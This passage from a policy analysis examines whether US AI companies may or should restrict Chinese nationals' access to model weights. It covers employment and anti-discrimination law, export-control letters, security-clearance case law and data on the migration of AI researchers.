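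People who disagree about excluding Chinese nationals are often disagreeing about *q* without saying so. They will put *q* near the bottom of the table if they think the Chinese government relies almost entirely on its own citizens, and near the top if they think most thieves want money. The three AI cases fit either view. Two of the three men are Chinese nationals, but one of those two was convicted of theft for private gain and the other is accused of taking code to an American company.

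A state can also change *q* by recruiting different people. If American companies stopped employing Chinese nationals, Chinese intelligence would have more reason to approach staff of other nationalities. It already recruits some Americans without family in China. In 2018 a jury convicted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, of conspiring to pass defence secrets to China. Recruiting such people may be slower and more expensive, so a ban could still reduce the number of insiders. But a *q* measured before the ban would overstate how well the ban worked.

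Better data would narrow the range. The counts that Grassley and Banks requested would help establish *g*. To estimate *q*, researchers would also need the companies' records of suspected thefts, with each suspect's nationality and the intended recipient. The records would need to include cases that ended in a quiet dismissal or a civil suit. They would still omit every insider the companies never noticed.

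## What US employment law allows

Private employers in the United States can generally reject or dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids. Several laws restrict decisions connected with citizenship, birthplace or ancestry, so a company might not be free to act even on solid evidence that employees of one nationality were more likely to steal. These laws protect different people. An engineer on a work visa who is rejected for a job may have no claim under one of them and a strong claim under another.

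### Citizenship status: section 1324b

Congress passed section 1324b of the immigration code in 1986, together with penalties for employers who hire unauthorised immigrants. Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* explains that the section reflects concern for both American workers and immigrants with permission to work. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2020), an employer may not refuse to hire or decide to fire a "protected individual" because of their citizenship status.

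People on work visas are not protected individuals, so the engineer raised in Ohio has no claim under this rule if a company rejects her because she is not a US citizen. Green-card holders are protected at first, but they lose the protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. A British researcher who has had a green card for thirty years and never applied is probably unprotected, although export law treats him like a citizen.

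The section covers hiring, recruitment for a fee and dismissal, but not what an employee works on. A company that hires a refugee and then denies her access to its model weights because of her citizenship has probably not violated the section, though it may have violated other laws. If the company refused to hire her because the job involves the weights, it would probably violate the section.

An employer may discriminate by citizenship status where that is necessary to comply with a law, regulation or executive order, or where a government contract requires it. The attorney general can also determine that such a restriction is essential for an employer to do business with a government agency. Without new legislation, that power could allow an AI company that supplies the Pentagon to hire only citizens. An employer may also prefer a citizen to a non-citizen, but only if the two are equally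 qualified.

The statute sets a first-violation penalty of $250 to $2,000 for each person the company discriminated against, and the government has since raised these amounts for inflation. A judge can also order the company to hire the person and pay lost wages. These sums are small for a frontier AI company, unless it has turned away many people from highly paid jobs.

### National origin: Title VII and *Espinoza v. Farah*

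Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers hiring, assignments, promotions and dismissal. National origin means the country where a person was born or their ancestors came from. Title VII does not list citizenship as a protected characteristic.

The Supreme Court dealt with that gap in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973). Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas, applied for a job as a seamstress. Farah rejected her because it did not employ non-citizens. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that this was not national-origin discrimination. More than 96% of the workers at the San Antonio plant were of Mexican ancestry, so the company was not trying to exclude Mexican Americans.

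The ruling gives less support to a company that wants to exclude only Chinese citizens, because Farah turned away non-citizens from every country. The Court added that an employer could not accept non-citizens of Anglo-Saxon background and reject those of Mexican ancestry. It also said that a citizenship rule is unlawful if it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizenship requirements* (2014) repeats the "purpose or effect" test.

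Section 703(g) of Title VII also makes an exception for national security. An employer may reject or dismiss someone who fails a security requirement for the job, or for access to the premises, if the requirement comes from a security programme under a federal statute or executive order. *New EEOC Issuance on National Origin Discrimination* (2025) notes that such requirements may relate to national origin in some circumstances. A defence contractor can therefore dismiss an engineer who fails to get a required clearance. OpenAI could not create the same exception by writing its own security policy.

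A separate exception lets employers consider national origin when it is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning a trait that the job really requires. The Code of Federal Regulations requires a strict reading of this exception. A company that barred people of Chinese origin from handling model weights would have to argue that the job requires this, which is hard if it lets US citizens of Chinese descent handle them.

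### Section 1981 and California's law

Section 1981 dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 and gives "all persons" the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens. It covers employment because a job is a contract. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), a case brought by an Iraqi-born professor, the Supreme Court held that Section 1981 prohibits discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics, but not on place of origin alone.

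Federal appeals courts disagree about whether section 1981 forbids private employers to discriminate on the basis of alienage (not being a citizen). The court in New York has held that it does, and the one in New Orleans has held that it does not. The appeals court that covers California ruled in *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024) that a US citizen could sue under section 1981 over an alleged preference for visa holders. Its earlier decisions also protect non-citizens, so an engineer rejected because of her citizenship would probably have a claim in San Francisco that she might not have in Texas. Title VII limits compensatory and punitive damages to $300,000 per person at the largest employers, but section 1981 has no limit.

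California's Fair Employment and Housing Act bars discrimination by national origin and ancestry. State regulations also forbid discrimination by immigration status unless the employer proves by clear and convincing evidence that federal immigration law requires it. The act has an exception for federal and California security regulations, but a company's own judgement that visa holders are risky would not qualify.

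| Law | What it covers | Does it protect someone on a work visa? | Exception most relevant to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1324b | Citizenship status | No | A law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the rule |
| Title VII | National origin and race | Yes, but not from a rule about citizenship alone | A federal security programme imposes the requirement |
| Section 1981 | Race, ancestry and, in some courts, alienage | Probably, in California | None in the text |
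| California's act | National origin, ancestry and immigration status | Yes | Federal or state security regulations |

### Enforcement against exporters

In April 2023 the Justice Department published a fact sheet for employers who deal with export-controlled technology, and revised it in March 2024. The department reasons that the EAR and ITAR restrict what a company may release to a worker but contain no rules about whom it may hire. If a company needs a licence before an engineer can see a file, it can apply for one, but it cannot cite the requirement as a reason to advertise for citizens only.

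The fact sheet also tells employers to check export status only for jobs that involve controlled items, and to keep that check separate from Form I-9, which verifies permission to work. The control lists have no category for model weights as such, so an AI company cannot ask employees about their export status just because they handle weights. It would need to show that the job involves a listed item.

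General Motors combined its export-compliance check with its check that new hires could legally work in the US. The Justice Department found that, until at least September 2021, the company required green-card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, although no export licence is needed for them. General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 and change its procedures. The law firm Pillsbury described the case as the latest of several in which the department had pursued companies over hiring procedures meant to support export compliance.

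The General Motors case is relevant to the request by Senators Grassley and Banks for counts of Chinese nationals. A company usually knows the citizenship of staff whose visas it sponsors, but a green-card holder can prove permission to work without revealing theirs. The company could ask for a foreign passport, but that practice led to the case. A voluntary survey after hiring, kept separate from employment decisions, could reduce the risk, but the count would be incomplete.

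In the department's best-known case, the Justice Department alleged in August 2023 that SpaceX had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying, and refused to consider them, between September 2018 and May 2022. It also alleged that SpaceX had hired only citizens and green-card holders for the first two years of that period. The jobs included cooks, dishwashers and baristas as well as rocket engineers. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations* reports that Elon Musk had claimed federal restrictions on sharing national security technology barred the company from hiring anyone except citizens and green-card holders. The department answered that refugees and people with asylum, like citizens, can see controlled technology without a licence.

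No judge decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. SpaceX argued in a Texas federal court that the administrative judges who hear these cases hold office unconstitutionally, and the court paused the proceedings. In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, the Justice Department asked to drop the case for good. An administrative judge dismissed it on February 24, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ Drops Case Against SpaceX for Discriminatory Hiring Practices Against Immigrants* (2025). The dismissal prevents the department from bringing the same charges against SpaceX again, but it doesn't change section 1324b or give other employers a precedent.

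### Enforcement since 2025

The Justice Department now uses Section 1324b mainly against employers who prefer visa holders. It relaunched its Protecting U.S. Workers Initiative in 2025. In the department's announcement of an early settlement, Attorney General Pamela Bondi said that "American workers seeking jobs in their own country deserve priority". But the statute lets an employer prefer a citizen only when two candidates are equally qualified.

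In August 2026, OpenAI settled Justice Department allegations that it had discriminated against US workers when sponsoring employees for green cards, a process in which a company must first look for qualified US workers. Investigators found that OpenAI had left the jobs off its careers website, required applications by post and advertised on the radio late at night, according to the department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*. OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig agreed to pay $1.2 million in penalties and set aside $2 million for back pay, over fewer than ten positions. OpenAI denied the allegations, according to the department's *Settlement Agreement*.

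A frontier AI company can get into trouble for making it hard for Americans to compete with a visa holder it already employs, but it runs little risk under section 1324b if it stops hiring visa holders. A cautious legal department that looked only at this statute would lean towards hiring citizens, even if no one had judged that visa holders are more likely to steal.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has moved in the same direction. In February 2025 its acting chair, Andrea Lucas, promised to protect American workers from "anti-American" bias. But the EEOC (2025) acknowledged in the same announcement that Title VII generally means employers "cannot prefer American workers" either. In *EEOC's Anti-American Bias Focus Will Test Scope of Title VII* (2025), Bloomberg Government expected the campaign to test the limits of the law on national origin.

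In November 2025 the EEOC published a fact sheet that, according to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*, rejects customer preference as an excuse for hiring foreign workers over Americans. The same principle should apply when a customer prefers Americans. A Pentagon official's complaint about a company's Chinese staff, such as Emil Michael's about Anthropic, would be a customer preference unless the government made it a contract term or a security requirement.

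The EEOC has also retreated from disparate-impact claims, which challenge a neutral rule because it harms one group much more than others and the employer cannot show a business need for it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in June 2026 that such liability conflicts with constitutional equal protection, according to Employment Law Worldview's *EEOC's Shifting Priorities and Strategies*. Representative Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House education and workforce committee, accused the EEOC of giving up enforcement of a Title VII prohibition. The EEOC's regulatory agenda also scheduled a final rule for July 2026 to rescind the national-origin guidelines that contain the "purpose or effect" test, according to the National Law Review. Constangy's *The Big Ten* attributes that plan mainly to a dispute over English-only rules at work.

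These changes matter for a rule about foreign ties, which is neutral on its face but would mostly affect Chinese staff. The EEOC is now unlikely to sue over such a rule, but employees can still bring their own claims, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an agency cannot repeal a statute. A company that relies on the current enforcement policy also risks that policy changing, and its former employees will still have documents they could use as evidence.

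### An advertisement for "US citizens only"

Suppose an AI company advertises a job on its weights-security team as "US citizens only" when no contract or regulation requires this. The company has probably broken section 1324b, because it has excluded refugees, people with asylum and recent green-card holders. The tie-break rule doesn't protect the company, since it never compared anyone's qualifications.

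If the team does classified work under a government contract, the company can probably run the advertisement, because the job requires a clearance and generally only citizens can get one. It should use the wording only for those jobs. If it put the wording on every vacancy because one team has a classified contract, it would be restricting other jobs without a legal reason, as the department accused SpaceX of doing with its baristas.

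A company can still find out which applicants may see export-controlled technology without a licence. It can explain that the job involves such technology, state that those who don't need a licence include green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum, and ask applicants whether they would need authorisation. For the purposes of export law, this protects the technology just as well as the citizens-only advertisement would.

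### Refusing a Chinese citizen on a work visa

If the company turns down the engineer raised in Ohio for the same job, she has no claim under Section 1324b based on citizenship status. Whether she has another claim depends on the company's reason.

If the company hires nobody on a visa, *Espinoza* protects it fairly well under Title VII. If it hires British and Indian citizens on visas and refuses only Chinese citizens, a rejected Chinese applicant can argue that it treated her worse because of her national origin. The company would reply that it based its decision on her citizenship, not her ancestry, and that it would have hired a US citizen of Chinese descent.

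*Fortino v. Quasar* (1991) gives that reply some support. The federal appeals court in Chicago allowed a Japanese-owned company to favour Japanese citizens on temporary assignment, although nearly all Japanese citizens are also of Japanese origin. But a treaty gave that company the right to choose its executives, and the court did not want Title VII to nullify the treaty. An American AI company that excludes Chinese citizens has no such treaty right.

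A company that turned away every visa holder would therefore be safer under Title VII than one that excluded only Chinese citizens, even though the narrower rule fits the security argument better and rejects fewer people. Neither rule is safe in California, because of section 1981 and the state's ban on discrimination by immigration status.

The company might instead explain that employing her would require an export licence, which could take a long time to get and might be refused. That is a better reason than her passport alone, provided the job involves controlled technology and the company treats every applicant who needs a hard-to-get licence the same way. It is still risky, because how hard a licence is to get depends largely on the applicant's nationality. The company would avoid most of the problem by hiring her and keeping her off the controlled work until the licence arrives.

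### Moving a Chinese-born US citizen off a project

Suppose a manager reads about an arrest at OpenAI and moves an engineer born in Shanghai from the team that handles the model weights to one that builds billing software, at the same salary. Section 1324b doesn't cover transfers, but Title VII does. Since *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), an employee who challenges a transfer under Title VII has to show only some harm to the terms of the job, not a significant one. Losing the most prestigious work in the company should meet that standard.

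If a manager reassigns a US citizen because he was born in China, the company has almost no defence. Export law gives it no reason to restrict a citizen, and its own worry about espionage does not meet section 703(g), the national security exception in Title VII. If the reason was his Chinese ancestry, he can also sue under section 1981, which does not cap damages.

The outcome is less certain if the company acted because of his yearly visits to his parents. An employer may consider travel and close relatives abroad if it asks everyone in the same job about them. He would look for evidence that the company did not, such as a colleague born in Ohio who was never asked about her wife's parents in Beijing. A jury could conclude from such evidence that the company was using travel as a cover for birthplace.

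Even a consistently applied rule could lead to a disparate-impact claim, and the company would then have to justify the rule as necessary for the business. A rule that covers only the few people who can copy the weights is much easier to justify than one that covers all research staff. The company could also keep an affected employee on the team and require a second person for every action on the weights. If that requirement applied to the whole team, the employee would have little basis for a discrimination claim.

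### Excluding staff because a government letter demands it

Section 1324b allows citizenship discrimination that is needed "to comply with law, regulation, or executive order". An "is informed" letter, such as the one sent to Anthropic in June 2026, is not clearly any of these.

There is a good argument that discrimination required by a Commerce Department letter to a single company falls within the exception. The exception covers discrimination needed to comply with a regulation, so the letter doesn't have to be a regulation itself. The department sends such letters under a published regulation that makes them binding, and a company that ignores one risks prosecution. The opposing argument is that Congress named public instruments in the exception and left out orders to a single company, and that courts usually read exceptions to civil rights laws narrowly. The Justice Department's fact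 sheet does not discuss such letters, and the question seems to be untested in court.

The answer hardly matters for a letter like the one in June, which covered foreign persons. The export-control definition of that term excludes everyone whom section 1324b protects from citizenship discrimination, so a company that followed the letter exactly would not need the exception. If a company misread the letter and dismissed its green-card holders, the exception would not protect it, because the letter did not require those dismissals.

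The question would matter if a later letter covered all Chinese citizens, including those with green cards. Even then, the letter would probably give a company only a limited excuse for dismissing them, because a ban on releasing a model to certain employees does not require their dismissal. The Justice Department's view that export rules contain no hiring requirements would also apply. The company would be safest if it removed the employees' access to the model, kept paying them and applied for licences.

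A letter limited to one nationality would also raise a Title VII problem. Section 703(g) covers requirements for holding a job or entering premises under a federal security programme, and a licence requirement for using a model is not obviously either. A judge would be reluctant to punish a company for obeying a federal order that gave it ninety minutes' notice, but might be less forgiving if the company kept the staff out after the order ended.

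### When the government makes the rule

Congress could remove most of these problems by passing a law that requires AI companies to exclude certain people. A specific new statute would prevail over section 1324b and Title VII. Excluded employees would then have to challenge the government under the Constitution, which does not bind private employers.

Federal courts defer heavily to Congress and the president on the treatment of non-citizens. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress deny a Medicare programme to non-citizens who had not been permanent residents for five years. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it applied a lenient test and upheld limits on entry for nationals of several countries. That case was about people outside the United States, and an engineer already living and working in California has stronger rights. Even so, a federal ban on Chinese nationals handling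 model weights would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. The same ban would be much harder for a state to defend, because courts apply strict scrutiny to most state discrimination against lawful permanent residents.

The legality of a nationality limit also depends on which part of the government imposes it. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), five Chinese residents of San Francisco challenged a Civil Service Commission rule that kept non-citizens out of most federal jobs. The Supreme Court struck it down because the commission's job was to run the civil service, and it could not justify the rule by foreign-policy interests that were the responsibility of Congress and the president. President Ford then restored the exclusion by executive order, and lower courts upheld it. The Commerce Department has a stronger position than the commission had, because Congress put it in charge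 of export controls for national security. A statute or presidential order would still be legally safer than a letter from the commerce secretary.

An employee would have few other ways to challenge such a letter. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export-control act from the usual court review of agency action, so she would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

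Courts look far more closely at federal rules that sort US citizens by race or ancestry. The government must show that such a rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. National security is a compelling interest, but a ban on citizens of Chinese descent would not be narrowly tailored if limits on copying could protect the weights equally well. The Supreme Court accepted the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), but in *Trump v. Hawaii* it called that decision gravely wrong. The engineer born in Shanghai would have a strong case against a federal rule based on his ancestry or birthplace. His case would be much weaker against a federal rule about close relatives in China that applied to every citizen.

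### *Department of the Navy v. Egan*

The government's decisions about security clearances are subject to the least outside review. The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine facility, because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem. It then dismissed him because his job required one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the refusal. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the right procedure.

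The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, which outsiders are badly placed to second-guess. The polygraph figures suggest that the agencies may not be good at these predictions either. The Court was deciding who should be responsible for a wrong prediction, and it left that responsibility with the agency.

Appeals courts have since applied *Egan* to most discrimination claims. An engineer who believes an adjudicator refused her a clearance because of her Chinese ancestry generally cannot have a court decide whether she is right. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the appeals court in Washington allowed a narrow exception for employees whose colleagues knowingly made false reports about them to security officials. Courts have disagreed about whether an employee can bring a constitutional claim over an individual clearance refusal.

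Section 703(g) also protects her employer by letting the company remove her from a job that requires a clearance once the government has refused her one. If a private company had excluded her for the same reason on its own, she could have demanded its emails and questioned her manager under oath. A clearance requirement for AI staff would therefore remove the usual way to find out whether someone was excluded for their ancestry, which is a serious argument for keeping the number of jobs that require clearance small.

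### California's background-report law

Companies that vet staff themselves must also follow rules on background reports. Most frontier AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer uses an outside firm's report on a person's character or way of life. As Just Security explains, the employer must describe the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written permission and offer the candidate a copy of the report.

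Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, criticised this law before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April. Lyons (2026), in *Stealth Stealing*, argued that it in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. He asked Congress to override it and give companies, especially in technology, federal authority to run such checks. His concern about candidates seeing the results is reasonable, because a spy who reads that a company found his payments from a firm in Shenzhen learns what to hide next time and can warn whoever is paying him.

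But the act does not forbid these checks, and it permits more secrecy than Lyons's testimony suggests. Its notice and permission rules for employers don't apply to investigations of suspected wrongdoing, and a reporting agency can withhold some of its sources. The act mostly doesn't cover assessments by a company's own counterintelligence staff, although the company may have to hand over public records it collects. Lyons's complaint is strongest for routine checks by outside firms on people who aren't yet under suspicion, which make up most vetting before hiring.

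Overriding the California act alone would not give him what he wants. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires an employer to give a candidate a copy of an outside agency's report before rejecting them because of it. That law has an exception for national security investigations, but only federal agencies can use it. Congress would have to amend the federal act as well as override California's.

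The main reason to keep the right to a copy is that reports contain mistakes. Many different Chinese names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet, so a search can easily attach one person's employer or criminal record to another. The report may also be the only evidence a rejected candidate gets that the company counted her birthplace against her. Without it, she would have little chance of discovering a violation of her rights under Title VII.

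Lyons's testimony gives companies another reason to tell researchers about reports on them. He told the senators that researchers who join talent programmes often don't know that the sponsor works for the Chinese government, and that Chinese nationals are often the first victims of the system. A researcher in that position could explain a suspicious grant if the company told her about it, but a company that keeps the report secret will treat her the same as someone who took the money knowingly.

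Khawam and Schnabel propose a narrower override, covering only the procedural requirements that cause the problem and only defined sensitive roles at AI companies. Most staff would keep the protections. Congress could narrow it further by letting a company withhold only the passages that would expose an intelligence source.

Another of Lyons's proposals would conflict less with employment law. He wants the government to name organisations that recruit for economic espionage, and to make it a crime to knowingly accept money or other benefits from them. He argues that companies need this as grounds to dismiss employees who belong to such programmes. In most states a company can already dismiss someone for hiding a second salary, but with a public list it would know which payments to look for. The rule would apply equally to an American professor and a Chinese engineer, so neither could complain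 that the company had judged them by their citizenship.

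## What restrictions would cost in talent

A restriction on foreign staff that held up in court could still weaken American AI companies, if losing researchers hurt them more than the thefts it prevented would have. Published figures cover only parts of that loss, and people often cite them as evidence of things they don't measure.

### The 70% figure

Khawam and Schnabel write in Just Security that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were born or educated abroad. The number comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET listed the 100 authors at US institutions with the most AI papers between 2010 and 2021, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index, which combines the two. Removing overlaps left 217 people. CSET searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and other public sources, and found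 that at least 152 of them had been born or educated outside the United States. Fifty came from China and 14 from India.

A foreign degree was enough to be counted among the 152, so an American with a doctorate from Oxford would be included. About 74% of the 217 worked mainly at universities while they were publishing. Most of those from abroad were over 45 and had probably arrived before 2010, which gave them plenty of time to become citizens, though CSET makes no claim about anyone's immigration status. Although the figure is good evidence that immigration built American AI research, it is a poor guide to how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic a nationality rule would exclude today.

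### First degrees from China

*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), by the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, covered a larger group: researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It classified each researcher by the country of their first degree. The Economist repeated the method in 2026, using a random sample of 600 papers, with almost 4,000 authors, from the December 2025 conference.

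| NeurIPS conference | Authors worldwide with a Chinese first degree | Authors at US institutions with a Chinese first degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 27% |
| 2022 | 47% | 38% |
| 2025 | 50% | about 35% |

The 2019 figure for US institutions comes from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the 2022 figure from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. By 2025, authors at US institutions were as likely to have a first degree from China as from the United States.

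The Economist warns that the NeurIPS conference may not represent the whole field. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, while many of the best researchers in America work at secretive companies that publish little. Conference data are therefore least representative of the companies at the centre of the dispute.

The country where someone took their first degree is also a rough guide to their origin. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, who worked on OpenAI's video model Sora. He grew up in China and finished high school in Nanjing, but counts as American because he took his first degree at Berkeley.

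The two engineers from earlier sections show how much these measures differ from citizenship. Suppose the one born in Shanghai earned his first degree there, and the one raised in Ohio earned hers in Ohio.

| Measure | US citizen born in Shanghai | Chinese citizen raised in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Born or educated abroad | Counted | Counted |
| First degree from China | Counted | Not counted |
| Chinese national | Not counted | Counted |

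A ban on Chinese nationals would follow the last row, which is the one for which nobody has published figures at AI companies.

The claim that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions is probably wrong. Khawam and Schnabel attribute it to MacroPolo, and it matches a figure on a website under MacroPolo's name, where *The Global AI Talent Tracker* is labelled version 3.0 and lists no authors. The site puts the share of China-educated researchers who work in China at 11%, whereas The Economist, using MacroPolo's own method, found that 68% had stayed there. The site also carries *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers*, an article dated June 2020 that reports data from a conference held in December 2024. Anyone who relies on the 72% figure will greatly overestimate the share of China-educated researchers that the United States could lose.

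### Inside the companies

Outsiders have only partial information about who works at the AI companies. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining. All 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. The Economist looked up 483 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The two figures are hard to compare, because the first covers a few star recruits and the second includes people in marketing and design. Together they suggest that Chinese researchers hold a larger share of the most senior technical jobs, where a restriction would do most damage, than of all jobs at a company.

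The Biden White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates at US universities. Many of them later become permanent residents or citizens. In the defence industry, where many jobs require a clearance, half of the science and engineering workers with advanced degrees are foreign-born, according to the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024). Generally only citizens can hold a clearance, so many of those workers must have naturalised.

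The wait for a green card depends on the applicant's country. CSET reported that in late 2022, a Chinese professional with an advanced degree waited about four years for a common type of employment-based green card, while an Indian professional with the same level of education waited at least 11. A rule that covered every foreign person except green-card holders, as the June 2026 order did, would restrict Indian researchers for much longer than Chinese ones, although hardly anyone in this debate is worried about India. Granting green cards faster, or citizenship faster, as Katrina Mulligan wants, would reduce the number of people covered by such a rule.

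### Who stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang tested the fear that Chinese researchers are leaving. They took the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had a first degree from China and worked at a US institution, and looked up where each was in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or working as postdocs.

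That is a loss of a little over 2% a year, during a pandemic, a trade war and a federal campaign against Chinese espionage. The sample was only 100, but the true share who stayed is unlikely to be below about 79%. Supporters of restrictions can reasonably cite this as a sign that researchers put up with a lot before they leave.

But nobody had barred these people from their work. A researcher who stays despite long visa delays might leave if her employer locked her out of the models she was hired to improve. Everyone in the sample had also settled in the United States by 2019, so the study provides little evidence about younger people who are still choosing where to settle.

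Some departures are also much greater losses than others, which the average doesn't show. One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them. Two of the others took leading roles at large Chinese technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

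### After the China Initiative

The best-documented case of suspicion affecting scientists is the Justice Department's China Initiative. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, before the department ended the programme in February 2022, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, traced the institutions listed on more than 2.3 million papers and found a steady increase in the number of Chinese-origin scientists moving from the United States back to China. They also surveyed about 1,300 Chinese-origin scientists with tenured or tenure-track jobs at US universities, many of whom reported fear and anxiety. In the version published in 2023, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid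 applying for them.

Neither half of the study can show by itself that the Initiative caused departures. Employment records do not show why a scientist moved, and Chinese universities were becoming richer and better over the same years. Far more people consider emigrating than do it. Sheehan and Zhuang note that 42% of Chinese researchers at US universities in a separate 2021 survey felt racially profiled by the government, yet most of the AI researchers they followed stayed.

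Scientists who stay can also become less productive. From 2018 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, investigated grant holders over undisclosed ties to China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences afterwards, and that their work had less impact. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost their funding for several years. Only about half of the 12 were of Chinese heritage. Engineers at an AI company could similarly become less productive if they stopped discussing problems with Chinese colleagues for fear of breaking an access rule.

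By contrast, an earlier study of 2,000 people with recent AI doctorates from US universities found no decline in the share who stayed, according to Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?* But one of the main surveys the study relies on ran only to 2018, the year the Initiative began.

### Fewer arrivals, or more departures?

Newer figures look much worse, although the most alarming one is easy to misread. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a web page from the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports in a headline that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. The chart beside the headline shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. If 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave, net flow is 300. If departures rise to 970 and arrivals stay the same, net flow falls by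 90%, to 30.

The full chapter in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the 12-month average of the US net flow of AI talent at 324.6 at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. The United States was still gaining people in 2025, but far fewer than in 2022. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* dates the start of the decline to late 2022, so the second Trump administration's policies cannot have begun it, though they may have made it worse. The data leave out AI talent in China, so they are a poor guide to movement between the two countries.

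According to The Economist, 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad were back in China in 2019, and 28% were in 2025. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87 of 100 researchers stayed in the United States. They followed people who already had positions there, while the 28% includes recent graduates who never took an American job and people who studied in other countries. Most likely, established researchers mostly remain, but the United States is becoming less able to keep those at the start of their careers.

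More students also never leave China. The share of NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees who stayed in the country rose from about a third in 2019 to 68% in 2025. Some may have wanted to leave. Purdue University withdrew offers from more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. But people who had moved back to China cited a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families when they spoke to The Economist, none of which an American employer's access rules would change.

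### Moving the work instead of the worker

Companies can respond to limits on immigration by employing the same people elsewhere. In 2004, the United States cut the annual number of H-1B visas, its main visa for skilled workers. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinational companies that depended on these visas then hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China.

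Her finding applies to a visa ban but not to every restriction on AI staff. If Congress refused visas to Chinese researchers, Google could employ them in Toronto and keep their work, but America would lose the jobs and Google's model weights might become harder to guard. An export-control order like Commerce Secretary Lutnick's would prevent this, because his applied to foreign persons "wherever located". Such an order could be more expensive for a company than a visa ban.

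Restrictions could also discourage people from starting companies. IFP cites a study of 50 promising American AI start-ups in 2019, which found that 66% had at least one immigrant founder and that 72% of those founders had first come on student visas. In its 2025 proposals to the White House, IFP asked for clear guidance on how researchers with temporary visas can obey export rules when they turn their inventions into businesses.

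### What Beijing offers and what it forbids

China recruits from the same group. The Economist reports that its Qiming programme offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), generous research grants and help with housing. According to Just Security, Beijing has also approached leading researchers with no ties to China. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, but Who's Powering AI?* (2025) calls the contest largely zero-sum, since each Chinese-born researcher who works in America is one fewer for China. The Quincy Institute says that excluding people by nationality would speed up China's efforts to build its own research capacity.

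China already has much of the capacity it needs to build frontier AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its rivals in January 2025 with its R1 model, and none of R1's core contributors had a degree from outside China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* concludes that people who never left China are building its frontier AI. This weakens the claim that American hiring rules will decide the AI race, although experienced returnees could still help China.

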